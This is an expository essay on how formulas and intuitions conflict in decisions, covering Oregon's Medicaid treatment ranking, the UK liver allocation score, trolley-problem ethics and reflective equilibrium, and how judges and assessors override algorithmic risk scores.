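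One way to ask people how they value treatments is to have them compare numbers of patients. Baron and Ubel give the example of someone who rates a condition halfway between death and normal health. Taken literally, the rating means that curing 100 people is worth as much as saving 50 lives. But the same person might rather save 25 lives than cure the 100. A formula that used this second answer would value each cure at less than a quarter of a life, and life-saving treatments would move up the list.

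There is good evidence that the data were poor. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared Oregon's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The 1990 list was supposed to follow cost-effectiveness, but its correlation with the published ranking was −0.08, which is almost no relation. The comparison could include only treatments that somebody had studied, but it strongly supports Eddy on this point. It doesn't refute Hadorn, because many people would still object to the result for the cap and the operation, where the figures are invented and contain no errors.

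### When people reject their own ranking

Baron and Ubel suspected people would object even to a list built from their own values. They asked 70 people online to rate 16 treatments, with the costs shown, and then showed each person the ranking their ratings produced. Forty-seven wanted to move at least one treatment. They tended to move up expensive treatments and those with large benefits, but both correlations were only about 0.1.

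These people could still see the costs on the screen. Baron and Ubel think that people weigh both cost and benefit when they have to supply a number, but look mainly at benefit when they inspect a ranking. They describe an earlier experiment on two road safety programmes, one that would save 100 lives for $55 million and another that would save 30 for $12 million. Most people chose the first. Yet when researchers asked similar people how many lives the expensive programme would have to save to be as good as the cheap one, they usually gave a number above 100. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same kind of conflict between the prices people put on bets and the bets they chose. If this tendency explains part of the reaction in Oregon, the commissioners were uncomfortable partly because they overlooked what else the money could buy.

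But Baron and Ubel also found a fault in the ratings. People asked to rate life with a small cyst on the hand, which hurts mildly once a month, gave it an average of 92 out of 100. That makes the cyst about a twelfth as bad as death, so curing 12 or 13 cysts would be worth as much as saving one life, which few people believe. In one experiment, before half of their ratings, people had to say whether the treatment did more or less than half as much good as preventing a death. They had less desire to revise the ranking when they had answered this question first.

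If survey answers exaggerate minor complaints in this way, the tooth cap in the table might improve quality of life by only 0.01, not 0.1. Its cost per QALY would then rise to $1,000, which would move it far below the operation in the ranking. Someone shocked by seeing them side by side would have been right, even if she couldn't say which number was wrong.

### Moving treatments by hand

For its next list, the commission sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories first. Volunteers had held 47 community meetings, which produced 13 values, including prevention, equity and quality of life. With these in mind, each commissioner scored every category from 1 to 10 for its value to society, its value to a person who needed it, and how essential it was to basic health care. A commissioner might give infertility treatment 10 for its value to the individual but 2 for its value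 to society. The commissioners also weighted the three scores, compared their answers and could then change them.

Treatments that prevent death from an acute condition and lead to full recovery came first, so appendix surgery was now near the top. Maternity care came second, and treatments that do little or nothing for quality of life came last. The commission dropped cost from the calculation and ranked treatments within each category by net benefit, the difference in expected quality of life with and without treatment.

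The categories gave the rule of rescue a place in the list, but their boundaries were awkward. A condition counted as fatal if at least 1% of untreated patients would die, so a small difference in an estimated death rate could move a treatment far up or down the list. The commissioners therefore went through the list line by line and moved any treatment whose rank seemed unreasonable. In doing so they considered cost again, along with how common a condition was and what would happen if it went untreated. Where treatment for a severe illness ranked above the care that would have prevented it, they reversed the order.

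The commission's staff thought that these moves had affected about a quarter of the list. A 1992 evaluation by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, found much larger changes. The consumer advocate Terdal (2024) reprints the evaluation in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*. Of the 709 pairs, 53% had moved at least 25 lines and 24% at least 100. The legislature had agreed to fund the first 587 lines, and the moves carried 30 pairs above that cutoff and 30 below it. Net benefit had surprisingly little effect on a treatment's final place. The commission's own judgement mattered more than the doctors' estimates and survey answers it had spent many months collecting.

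That judgement may have improved the list by the formula's own standard, cost-effectiveness, even though the commissioners had stopped ranking by it. Tengs and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between the 1991 list and published estimates of cost-effectiveness, compared with −0.08 for the list the formula had produced from bad data. Their figures can't show whether the categories or the individual moves account for the difference.

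### The federal government objects

Oregon needed federal permission for the plan because it departed from Medicaid's rules. Louis Sullivan, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, refused it in August 1992. His department concluded that the list rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a nondisabled person's, which conflicted with the new Americans with Disabilities Act.

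The department objected mainly to the telephone survey. Under the commission's method, a treatment that saved a woman's life but left her in a wheelchair scored lower than one that restored her fully, and the size of the difference depended on how survey respondents rated life in a wheelchair. The department cited research showing that people without a disability underestimate the quality of life of people who have it. In the commission's own results, people who had experienced a problem also thought it less severe than those who hadn't. The survey made a real difference to the ranking. Replacing every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 services at least 30 places, and one would move 161.

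Better data, such as disabled people's ratings of their own lives, could fix part of this. But the department also rejected "ability to function" as a value for ranking treatments, no matter how accurately it was measured. Robert Kaplan, who had developed the survey's quality-of-life scale, was angry at the decision to remove quality of life. According to Baker, Kaplan objected that without it, the list undervalues treatments that improve a disabled person's life but neither save it nor cure the disability.

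According to DiPrete and Coffman, federal officials would accept only two objective factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The commission reluctantly dropped the survey data, and its members relied more on their own judgement to reflect what the public had told them. Disabled people could no longer object to a particular survey number, but they also had fewer numbers to inspect. The Clinton administration approved the revised plan, and the list took effect in 1994.

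### A formula the commissioners could accept

The list saved less money than its designers had hoped. DiPrete and Coffman report that the funded part cost about 90% as much as the whole list would have, because much of the most expensive care ranked high. The Incidental Economist's *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb* cites research that put the saving at about 2%. By 2007, however, more than 1.5 million Oregonians had received coverage under the plan at some point.

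In 2008 the state introduced a formula with more values in it. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* describes nine categories with weights from 1 to 100. The formula multiplies a treatment's category weight by the sum of its scores for healthy life, suffering, effects on other people, patients' vulnerability and, in some categories, preventing complications. It then multiplies the result by how well the treatment works and how often patients need it, and uses cost only to break ties. Treatment for schizophrenia scores 75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1, or 3,600, and treatment for a mild sprain scores 5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2 × 0.1, or 2.

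The commissioners moved fewer than 5% of lines by hand under this formula, compared with over 70% under the previous method. This suggests that many of the earlier moves reflected values the commissioners could state once they had seen a list that left those values out. It isn't independent proof that the new ranking is right, because the formula's designers had spent more than 15 years learning which rankings the commissioners would accept.

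The list's original use is now ending because of federal coverage rules, not a dispute over the ranking. Medicaid normally requires states to provide services in a sufficient amount, duration and scope, but a waiver let Oregon refuse treatments below the funding line. In 2022 federal regulators decided that the waiver must end by 1 January 2027. Most recently, in January 2026, they clarified that the state may no longer refuse a treatment because it falls below the line, according to a February letter from the Oregon Health Authority (2026).

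The state's draft plan, set out in *Notice of Intent* (Wilson, 2026), keeps the list as a guide to which treatments are medically necessary. In 2026 the list had 641 lines, of which the state funded 470. A state commission has reviewed the other 171 to identify treatments that Medicaid should cover because they are medically necessary. The state expects the additional care to raise its payments to health plans by only 0.7%. A bill to bring state law into line with the change failed in the 2026 session, so the health authority is making the change through its own regulations and contracts.

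### Ranking patients by the life they would gain

The UK's formula for allocating livers ranks people rather than treatments. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates organs, used to offer each liver to a transplant centre in the donor's region, where doctors chose a patient mainly by need. Since March 2018 it has offered most livers from brain-dead donors to named patients anywhere in the country. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to centres.

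For most adults, the order depends on the Transplant Benefit Score:

score = predicted days alive with a transplant − predicted days alive without one

Both predictions cover the next five years. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain how the designers chose the rule for offering livers. The designers built one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated who would have received livers under three rules, using patients whose records had not gone into the models. One rule favoured the patients most likely to die without a transplant, another favoured those likely to live longest after one, and the third used the difference between predicted survival with and without a transplant. The third did best when the designers compared the rules on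 deaths on the waiting list and years of life.

Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years, while survival after transplants did not fall. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* follows the scheme to September 2025. The table shows outcomes for adults one year after they joined the list for a non-emergency transplant. The rest left the list for other reasons.

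| Year of joining, from March | Died or became too ill | Received a transplant | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 11% | 65% | 19% |
| 2015 | 10% | 67% | 18% |
| 2016 | 11% | 71% | 14% |
| 2018 (scheme begins) | 6% | 74% | 16% |
| 2019 | 8% | 70% | 19% |
| 2020 | 12% | 61% | 20% |
| 2021 | 9% | 59% | 27% |
| 2022 | 9% | 60% | 25% |
| 2023 | 8% | 61% | 26% |

Except in the first year of the pandemic, the share of patients who died or became too ill has stayed below its level before the scheme. The difference is smaller two years after joining. Among patients who joined from March 2021 onwards, 11% to 13% had died or become too ill by then, compared with 12% to 14% before the scheme. The scheme may have only delayed the danger for some patients.

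The number of liver transplants from deceased donors also fell, from 1,017 in the year before the scheme to an average of about 883 a year afterwards. With fewer livers to share out, even an unchanged death rate might have been an achievement. But comparing different years can't show how much of the change the score caused.

### Why older patients moved up

The scheme shifted livers from younger patients to older ones. The table shows why. It gives the median prediction for each group among 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh.

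| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the usual British measure of liver disease, but the older patients' scores were almost twice as high. Some older patients could expect an offer while their disease was still too mild to meet the normal minimum for a transplant, but many younger patients had to become severely ill first. The American and Eurotransplant systems, which rank patients by the severity of their disease, don't favour either age group.

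One criticism is that the model may wrongly predict how long younger patients can safely wait. Once a patient receives a transplant, nobody can observe how long she would have lived without it, and the patients who remain on the list aren't a random sample.

The five-year limit raises a different problem, because the formula ignores any life a patient would gain beyond five years. Suppose a woman of 30 would live two years without a transplant and 25 years with one, while a man of 65 would live one year without and 12 years with. She would gain 23 years and he would gain 11. But within the next five years she gains three and he gains four, so the formula would give him the liver, even though it is meant to maximise the years of life gained.

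The limit has a practical defence, since a 25-year forecast would be much less reliable than a five-year one. The result also has a moral defence, because the shift towards older patients made the death rate on the waiting list roughly equal across ages. Someone who thinks everyone on the list should have the same chance of surviving the wait may approve of this, even if fewer years of life are saved in total. Someone who wants to save as many years as possible, or who thinks the young have a special claim because they have lived less, will want a different score.

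NHS Blood and Transplant has adjusted the formula since it came into use. It updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022. In May 2023, after its monitoring committee discussed the matter, it stopped counting whether a patient was already in hospital, although this had been a statistically significant predictor for patients without cancer. Such a change applies to every patient, whereas Oregon's commissioners usually moved one treatment at a time. Formulas can also go wrong by accident. An untested change introduced in September 2019, alongside updates to the kidney and pancreas schemes, altered which patients appeared in the liver ranking for eight days.

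### Bad data, missing values or misplaced feelings?

In Oregon, bad data probably explain many of the strangest rankings, but the commission never ran the same formula again with better figures, so nobody knows how many would have remained. The rule of rescue explains why people might reject even an accurate list. Baron and Ubel's experiments give some reason to think that part of this reaction should have given way to the costs, though the effect was weak. A commissioner looking at the tooth caps in 1990 could have been reacting to bad data, following the rule of rescue, or holding on to an intuition that should have given way to the costs, and she couldn't have told which from the strength of her reaction.

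The British dispute is easier to investigate because it concerns outcomes that people can count. Better predictions would show whether younger patients can wait as long as the model assumes, but they would not settle whether to count five years or a lifetime, or how much to care about equal chances of surviving the wait. NHS Blood and Transplant could repeat its original simulation with a ten-year limit and publish the deaths and years of life for each age group. People who dislike the present ranking could then see how many older patients would die under the one they prefer.

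## When a principle and a strong feeling conflict, which should give way?

Oregon's commissioners wanted to buy as much health as they could with the money available, but they felt strongly that the resulting list was wrong. Bad data made that conflict hard to interpret. Philosophers study similar conflicts through imaginary cases in which the facts are fixed.

In the best-known pair of cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A woman beside the track can throw a switch that sends the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people say she should. In the second case, she is on a footbridge over the track, next to a very large stranger, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him in front of it. Most people say she shouldn't, although this would also kill one person and save five. If her principle is to save as many lives as possible, she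 should push him, but she is horrified at the thought.

### The case for ignoring the horror

In *Ethics and Intuitions*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2005) argues that she should push. Singer, a utilitarian, judges acts by how much good they do overall. He begins by pointing out that other philosophers have failed to find a principle that justifies treating the two cases differently. One suggestion was that pushing the stranger uses him as a means of saving the others, while throwing the switch uses nobody. But suppose the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley will stop only if it hits a large man lying on the loop. Throwing the switch now uses him as a means too, yet most people still approve.

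Singer therefore turns to the psychologist Joshua Greene, who asked what causes these reactions rather than what justifies them. Greene thinks the thought of killing someone with one's bare hands provokes a strong emotional response, while the thought of throwing a switch does not. Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history people lived in small groups, where violence meant hitting, pushing or strangling, so they evolved strong feelings against it. Nobody could kill by redirecting a vehicle until a century or two ago. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago, and concludes that the woman should disregard the difference in how the two acts feel.

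He uses evolution only to weaken trust in certain feelings, not to show what is right. He thinks this argument leaves intact the belief that five deaths are worse than one. Evolution gave people little general love of strangers, so he suspects that this belief comes from reason. He also separates judging an act from praising the person who does it. People might sensibly refuse to praise someone who can push a stranger off a bridge, for fear that she will do it again when it saves nobody.

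### Does the brain research support this?

Greene's team scanned people's brains while they considered about 60 dilemmas, some involving "up close and personal" harm, some less direct harm, and some no moral content. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in several areas that researchers link to emotion. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, accepts that something like Greene's theory may be true but finds weaknesses in the evidence. One area linked to emotion was also more active when people approved of a personal harm for the greater good.

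Singer had also relied on a difference in response times. People who approved of personal harms took 6.8 seconds on average, and those who disapproved took 5.0, which seemed to suggest that the first group had to overcome a feeling. But the dilemmas included whether to push a hated boss off a building, which almost everyone rejected immediately. When Greene's team left out cases like that, they found no reliable difference.

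Other researchers found that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area damaged in Damasio's patient Elliot, were more willing than healthy people to approve of personal harms. This fits Greene's theory, though the patients' injuries may have extended to areas involved in reasoning. Berker points out that the finding is also a problem for anyone who recommends ignoring these feelings, because many such patients make disastrous decisions in their own lives.

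His main objection would stand even if the brain research were perfect. He reconstructs the best version of Singer and Greene's argument roughly as follows:

1. The feeling against pushing responds to how close and personal the harm is.
2. How close and personal a harm is makes no moral difference.
3. The feeling therefore responds to something irrelevant and deserves no weight.

The second step is a moral judgement, so no brain scan could establish it. Anyone who accepts the first two steps can reach the conclusion without knowing whether the feeling comes from emotion, evolution or something else. An evolutionary origin can't by itself discredit the feeling, since people's ability to do mathematics also evolved.

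The first step is doubtful too. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines five people sitting on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. Someone can push the turntable to carry them clear, but it will crush a bystander. Pushing it is close and personal, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. If the feeling against pushing the stranger responds to something subtler than closeness, that something might matter morally. Singer's opponents can also use the same kind of argument against him, by saying that someone who only counts lives overlooks that each life belongs to a different person.

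Berker is right that the research can't choose between principles, but it can show a person what her feelings respond to, which he accepts may be a useful hint. In one experiment, people who had just watched a funny clip from *Saturday Night Live* were more likely to approve of pushing the stranger than people who had watched a dull documentary. Discounting the clip's effect is still a moral judgement, but almost nobody would dispute it.

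In 2014 Greene argued more generally that automatic reactions are least reliable on problems that evolution, culture and personal experience haven't prepared us for. This resembles Kahneman and Klein's advice to trust intuitions formed through practice with good feedback. But while the nurses who sensed an infection could check their hunches against a blood test, no test shows whether the woman's horror is correct. As Berker says, people can't call a feeling an unreliable shortcut to the moral truth unless they already have some idea of what that truth is.

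### Reasons that arrive afterwards

Singer hopes that reasoning can overrule feeling, but the psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks it rarely does. In his best-known study, people read about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. As Singer recounts, most people quickly said this was wrong and then looked for reasons. They mentioned inbreeding or emotional harm, then remembered that the siblings had used contraception and hadn't been harmed. Many ended up saying they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding*.

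Haidt concluded that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people reason mainly to defend them. If so, the woman on the footbridge might say that she refuses to use the stranger as a means, then give up that reason when she learns about the looping track, but still refuse to push. Haidt gave reasoning a larger role between people than within one person. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he suggested that people often change one another's minds by describing a case in a way that prompts a new intuition.

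*The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), by Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman, challenged the study. They found that many people didn't believe the story's assurance that nobody would be harmed. Others thought that sex between siblings was wrong whatever its consequences, which is a reason even if an interviewer refuses to accept it. After taking these answers into account, the researchers found hardly anyone who condemned the act without a reason. Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that people who appeal to harm often fail to apply the same standard to other risky acts, so some of their reasons may still be excuses.

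The dispute affects how much we can conclude when someone can't defend a feeling. She may have no reason for it, may doubt what she has been told, or may have noticed something she can't yet put into words, as the nurses had. Haidt's evidence gives her grounds to distrust a reason she found only after deciding, but it doesn't show that her decision was wrong.

### Feelings that notice what an argument leaves out

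Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist, defended unexplained feelings in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning. He asked whether any argument could fully explain the horror of incest between father and daughter. Kass granted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them. But he held that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom", which reasoning cannot fully express.

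If that is right, the woman on the footbridge may have good reason to refuse even if she can't say what it is. But Kass gives no reliable way to recognise the crucial cases. Many people once felt the same revulsion at interracial marriage and could have called that wisdom too.

Bernard Williams made a more careful case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagined a botanist who arrives in a village where soldiers are about to shoot 20 innocent people. The soldiers offer to spare 19 if he shoots one himself. Williams objected that utilitarians make the choice look easy because they count only how many people die. They leave out that the botanist would be doing the killing, and that people are specially responsible for what they themselves do. As Singer acknowledges, Williams did not say that the botanist must refuse.

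Williams also objected to treating such feelings as mere discomfort to be weighed against an act's benefits. Someone who viewed her own horror that way would be treating part of her moral outlook like a headache. On his view, the woman might conclude that she should push the stranger and still be right to feel horror at having killed him.

Williams's claim is easier to assess than Kass's because Williams says what the feeling responds to. Others can ask whether it matters that she would be the killer, and whether it matters as much when she throws the switch, since she would be killing someone then too.

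### Adjusting each to fit the other

Singer would change the feeling, and Kass would often keep it. Nelson Goodman proposed a way to decide case by case. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he argued that people justify the rules of logic by amending a rule if it leads to an inference they refuse to accept, and rejecting an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit, a state he called *reflective equilibrium*. His method lets people revise a choice to fit an axiom, as Savage did, or revise a formula to fit their judgements, as Oregon's commissioners later did.

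Rawls started only from *considered* judgements, which exclude those that people make when they are frightened or upset, or when they stand to gain. He wrote in 1974 that people have considered judgements "at all levels of generality" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*), so they can be about general principles as well as particular cases. Singer's belief that five deaths are worse than one would therefore be one more judgement to fit in with the rest.

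Suppose the woman starts with three judgements about cases and considers two principles.

| Her judgement | "Never kill one person to save five" | "Always save the most lives" |
|---|---|---|
| A judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages | Agrees | Disagrees |
| A bystander may throw the switch | Disagrees | Agrees |
| A bystander must not push the stranger | Agrees | Disagrees |

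Neither principle fits all three of her judgements. If she adopts the rule against killing, she has to give up her approval of the switch. If she adopts the rule about saving lives, she has to approve of both the execution and the push. She could also keep all three and look for a more complicated principle, as philosophers have done for decades.

Critics say this method only tidies up what people already believe. The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that it "seems to amount to no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices" (quoted in Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025, *Reflective equilibrium*). Singer adds that Rawls was wrong to compare moral judgements with scientific data, because a scientific theory has to explain what people observe, while a moral theory has to determine what they ought to do. The right answer might contradict most of what they feel. Their feelings about suicide,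 for example, may come from a religion they no longer believe in.

Rawls's defenders reply that a *wide* equilibrium also includes background theories, such as evidence about where feelings come from, so it can lead people to reject those feelings. Singer does not object to a version that allows people to reject all their ordinary moral beliefs, but he thinks it would no longer be a distinctive method.

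### Testing the method on a computer

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a program so that they could examine claims of this kind. The program gives each combination of principles and judgements a score:

score = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness

*Account* measures how well the principles and judgements match. *Systematicity* is higher when a few principles have many implications. *Faithfulness* measures how many of the starting judgements survive. Their weights, *a*, *s* and *f*, add up to 1. The program first finds the principles that score best with the current judgements, then the judgements that score best with those principles, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The process always stops because the score never falls and the number of combinations is finite.

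In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) ran the program on the three judgements in the table, with weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The only general principle available was the rule against killing one person to save five. The program adopted it and reversed the judgement that a bystander may throw the switch. Judith Jarvis Thomson, the philosopher who named the trolley problem, had reached the same conclusion about the bystander in 2008.

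So the basic program kept the refusal to push and dropped the approval of the switch, which is the opposite of what Singer recommends. But this result depends on which cases and principles are on the list. If the rule about saving the most lives had been included, the program would have rejected it because it conflicts with two of the three judgements. With enough extra cases like the switch, the program could have accepted it. The program also gives every judgement equal weight, so a strong feeling counts the same as a faint one. Beisbart and colleagues say that adding different weights would be straightforward.

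They answer Brandt's charge by pointing to the weights as well. The method is conservative when faithfulness has a large weight, but it can overturn many starting judgements when that weight is small. Freivogel's poster *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* compared the program with two deliberately conservative methods. One only tidied the starting judgements, and the other dropped one at random if they conflicted. The program did better only with certain weights, generally those that favoured account and systematicity. This shows that the method can do more than tidy, but a program that moves further from its starting point may discard a good judgement as easily as a prejudice.

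Careful people could also reach different conclusions. In a 2023 study, Freivogel generated 13,000 sets of arguments at random and gave two simulated people different starting judgements on each. He looked at those who reached a full equilibrium, where the principles imply all of a person's judgements and nothing else. When both people in a pair had only one possible full equilibrium, they reached the same one 27% of the time. Still, only 7% of pairs started with judgements that could all be true together, while 31% of the pairs of outcomes were compatible.

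He then tried every possible starting point for 30 more sets of arguments. Typically, 870 starting points reached a full equilibrium, leading to just 22 different outcomes. Yet in all 30 sets, every statement appeared in at least one outcome and its opposite in another. The method therefore rules out many combinations of beliefs but no individual belief.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used a different model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* and found it surprisingly difficult for a whole community to settle on a small number of equilibria. According to Brun and colleagues, they later found that simulated people agree more often when they can see one another's verdicts. Seeing each other's verdicts would help a committee's members reach a decision, but they could also copy a mistake.

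No simulation has shown how the method performs in general. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) tested four versions of the program and found that the results depended heavily on details such as the weights and the number of statements. If the woman on the footbridge uses the method, she still has to decide how much weight to give to keeping her first reactions and how much to give to having a simple principle.

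### Letting the feelings settle

Goodman and Rawls describe a process that people carry out deliberately. Thagard thinks the mind does something similar unconsciously, and that a gut feeling is the result. In his theory of emotional coherence, each goal, action and belief has a degree of acceptance and an emotional charge, or *valence*. Both spread through a network of connections. Pushing the stranger feels bad because it is connected with killing, and good because it is connected with saving five people. The good feeling is weaker if the woman doubts his body would stop the trolley.

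Thagard defines coherence as satisfying as many connections as possible. If two things support each other, a person satisfies the connection by accepting both or rejecting both. If they conflict, she satisfies it by accepting one and rejecting the other. Pushing supports saving the five, and holding back supports not killing. Pushing conflicts with holding back and with not killing.

If she accepts pushing and saving the five, and rejects holding back and not killing, she satisfies all four connections. She also satisfies all four if she does the reverse, so coherence alone can't decide between the two options. Thagard's theory gives some goals priority in advance, and in this example that priority would decide which option she accepts. The theory may explain how her feeling forms, but it gives her no independent reason to trust that feeling.

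Thagard thinks emotional coherence may be better at describing how people decide than how they should decide. He therefore recommends a procedure he calls Informed Intuition. A person lists her goals and a broad range of actions, reflects on how much each goal matters, and checks the evidence that each action would achieve her goals. She makes an intuitive choice only after these steps, noticing how she reacts to each option, and asks other people whether her choice seems reasonable. On the footbridge, she would have to ask whether pushing the stranger would work before asking how she feels about it.

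### One long argument or many rough ones

The footbridge case assumes that pushing a man in front of a trolley will save five people, but people may refuse partly because such plans usually don't work. Berker notes that in a 2009 study by Greene and his colleagues, people who didn't fully believe that pushing would save the five were more likely to call it wrong.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote about plans that depend on many assumptions in *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person builds one explicit argument, estimates each part and follows it to its conclusion. In cluster thinking, she looks at the decision from several rough points of view and limits each one's influence according to how much she trusts it.

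Errors compound in a long argument because the probabilities of its steps multiply. Suppose the stranger will die if the woman pushes him, but he will save the five only if they can't get clear in time, nothing else would stop the trolley, he lands in the right place, and his body is heavy enough. If she gives each of these four conditions an independent 90% chance, she will conclude that the plan has a 66% chance of working and saves 3.3 lives on average. If each really has a two-thirds chance, the plan has a 20% chance of working and saves just under one life on average, which is less than the one she takes. By overestimating each step by about a third, she has overestimated the benefit more than threefold.

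Cluster thinking limits the damage a mistaken principle can do by weighing it against other considerations. In the footbridge case, counting lives favours pushing the man, but a person's horror at doing so counts against it, as do the long-standing rule against killing and the record of people who killed for a greater good that never came. Her horror is much weaker in the switch case, so the considerations together could favour pulling the switch. She could then give the same two answers as most people without finding one principle that explains both.

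Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for final decisions, but he thought sequence thinking was better for finding new ideas and for letting others see where an argument goes wrong. Because cluster thinking limits the weight of each view, a person using it might respond to the push in much the same way whether five lives or five million really depended on it. She may also be counting one feeling as three separate views if she trusts the rule and remembers the failed plans mainly because killing horrifies her.

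## What happens to people's judgement once a system advises them?

The woman on the footbridge had only her own principles and feelings to guide her. A parole officer may have a risk score, and anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot what to do. In both cases a person still makes the final decision, and institutions often count on that person to catch the system's mistakes. People can fail by ignoring good advice or by accepting bad advice.

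### Losing faith in a model that errs

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast how well students had done on a business degree, using details from their applications such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model used the same details to forecast the same students' results. In the first of five experiments, some people saw how accurate the model's forecasts for 15 students were, some saw how accurate their own were, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their pay for ten more forecasts would depend on their own answers or the model's.

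The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on this task, and nearly twice as large on another, ranking American states by number of air passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Those who saw both the model's and the human's results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better.

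The model missed a student's true position by about 23 percentile points on average, while people's own forecasts missed by about 27. Losing some confidence in the model was still reasonable, because its errors may have surprised people who had read that "thoughtful analysts" built it. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who hadn't seen its results and 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Pride can't fully explain this difference, because seeing the model's results also made people less willing to use it when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

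### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Many institutions go further and let professionals *override* a system by making a different decision from the one it recommends.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases in a large American city, where 62 judges decided which defendants to release before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

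A judge may override the algorithm often because she thinks jailing people before trial is worse than its designers did, rather than because she predicts badly. To separate her values from her predictions, the researchers compared each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would have made if it had released the same share of defendants. Suppose she releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, her overrides made the decisions less accurate, however lenient she wanted to be. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from other judges' decisions. They could do this because the court assigned cases almost at random.

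By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. But the remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm.

These better judges resembled the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. They seem to have differed in which other factors they considered. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, whereas the less accurate judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.

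The less accurate judges also overreacted to alarming cases. After hearing about a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, they released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came before them. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows their release rate falling by as much as roughly 12 percentage points. The extra detentions had no detectable effect on misconduct. One frightening case may have made other defendants seem more dangerous, much as liking a technology makes it seem safer, but the researchers didn't measure what the judges felt.

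The study provides little evidence about intuitions that people form face to face, because the judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes.

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct, and then reverted. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Her results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For instance, if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say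 that the algorithm recommended release.

### Overrides in other settings

Assessors also have a poor record when they override tools that predict reoffending. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covered 21 studies of eight tools. It measured accuracy as, in effect, how often a person who reoffended had a higher risk rating than a person who didn't, so guessing would score 50%. In studies that analysed the overridden cases separately, the tools' original ratings scored 67% and the assessors' revised ratings scored 59%, so the overrides lost nearly half of the tools' advantage over guessing.

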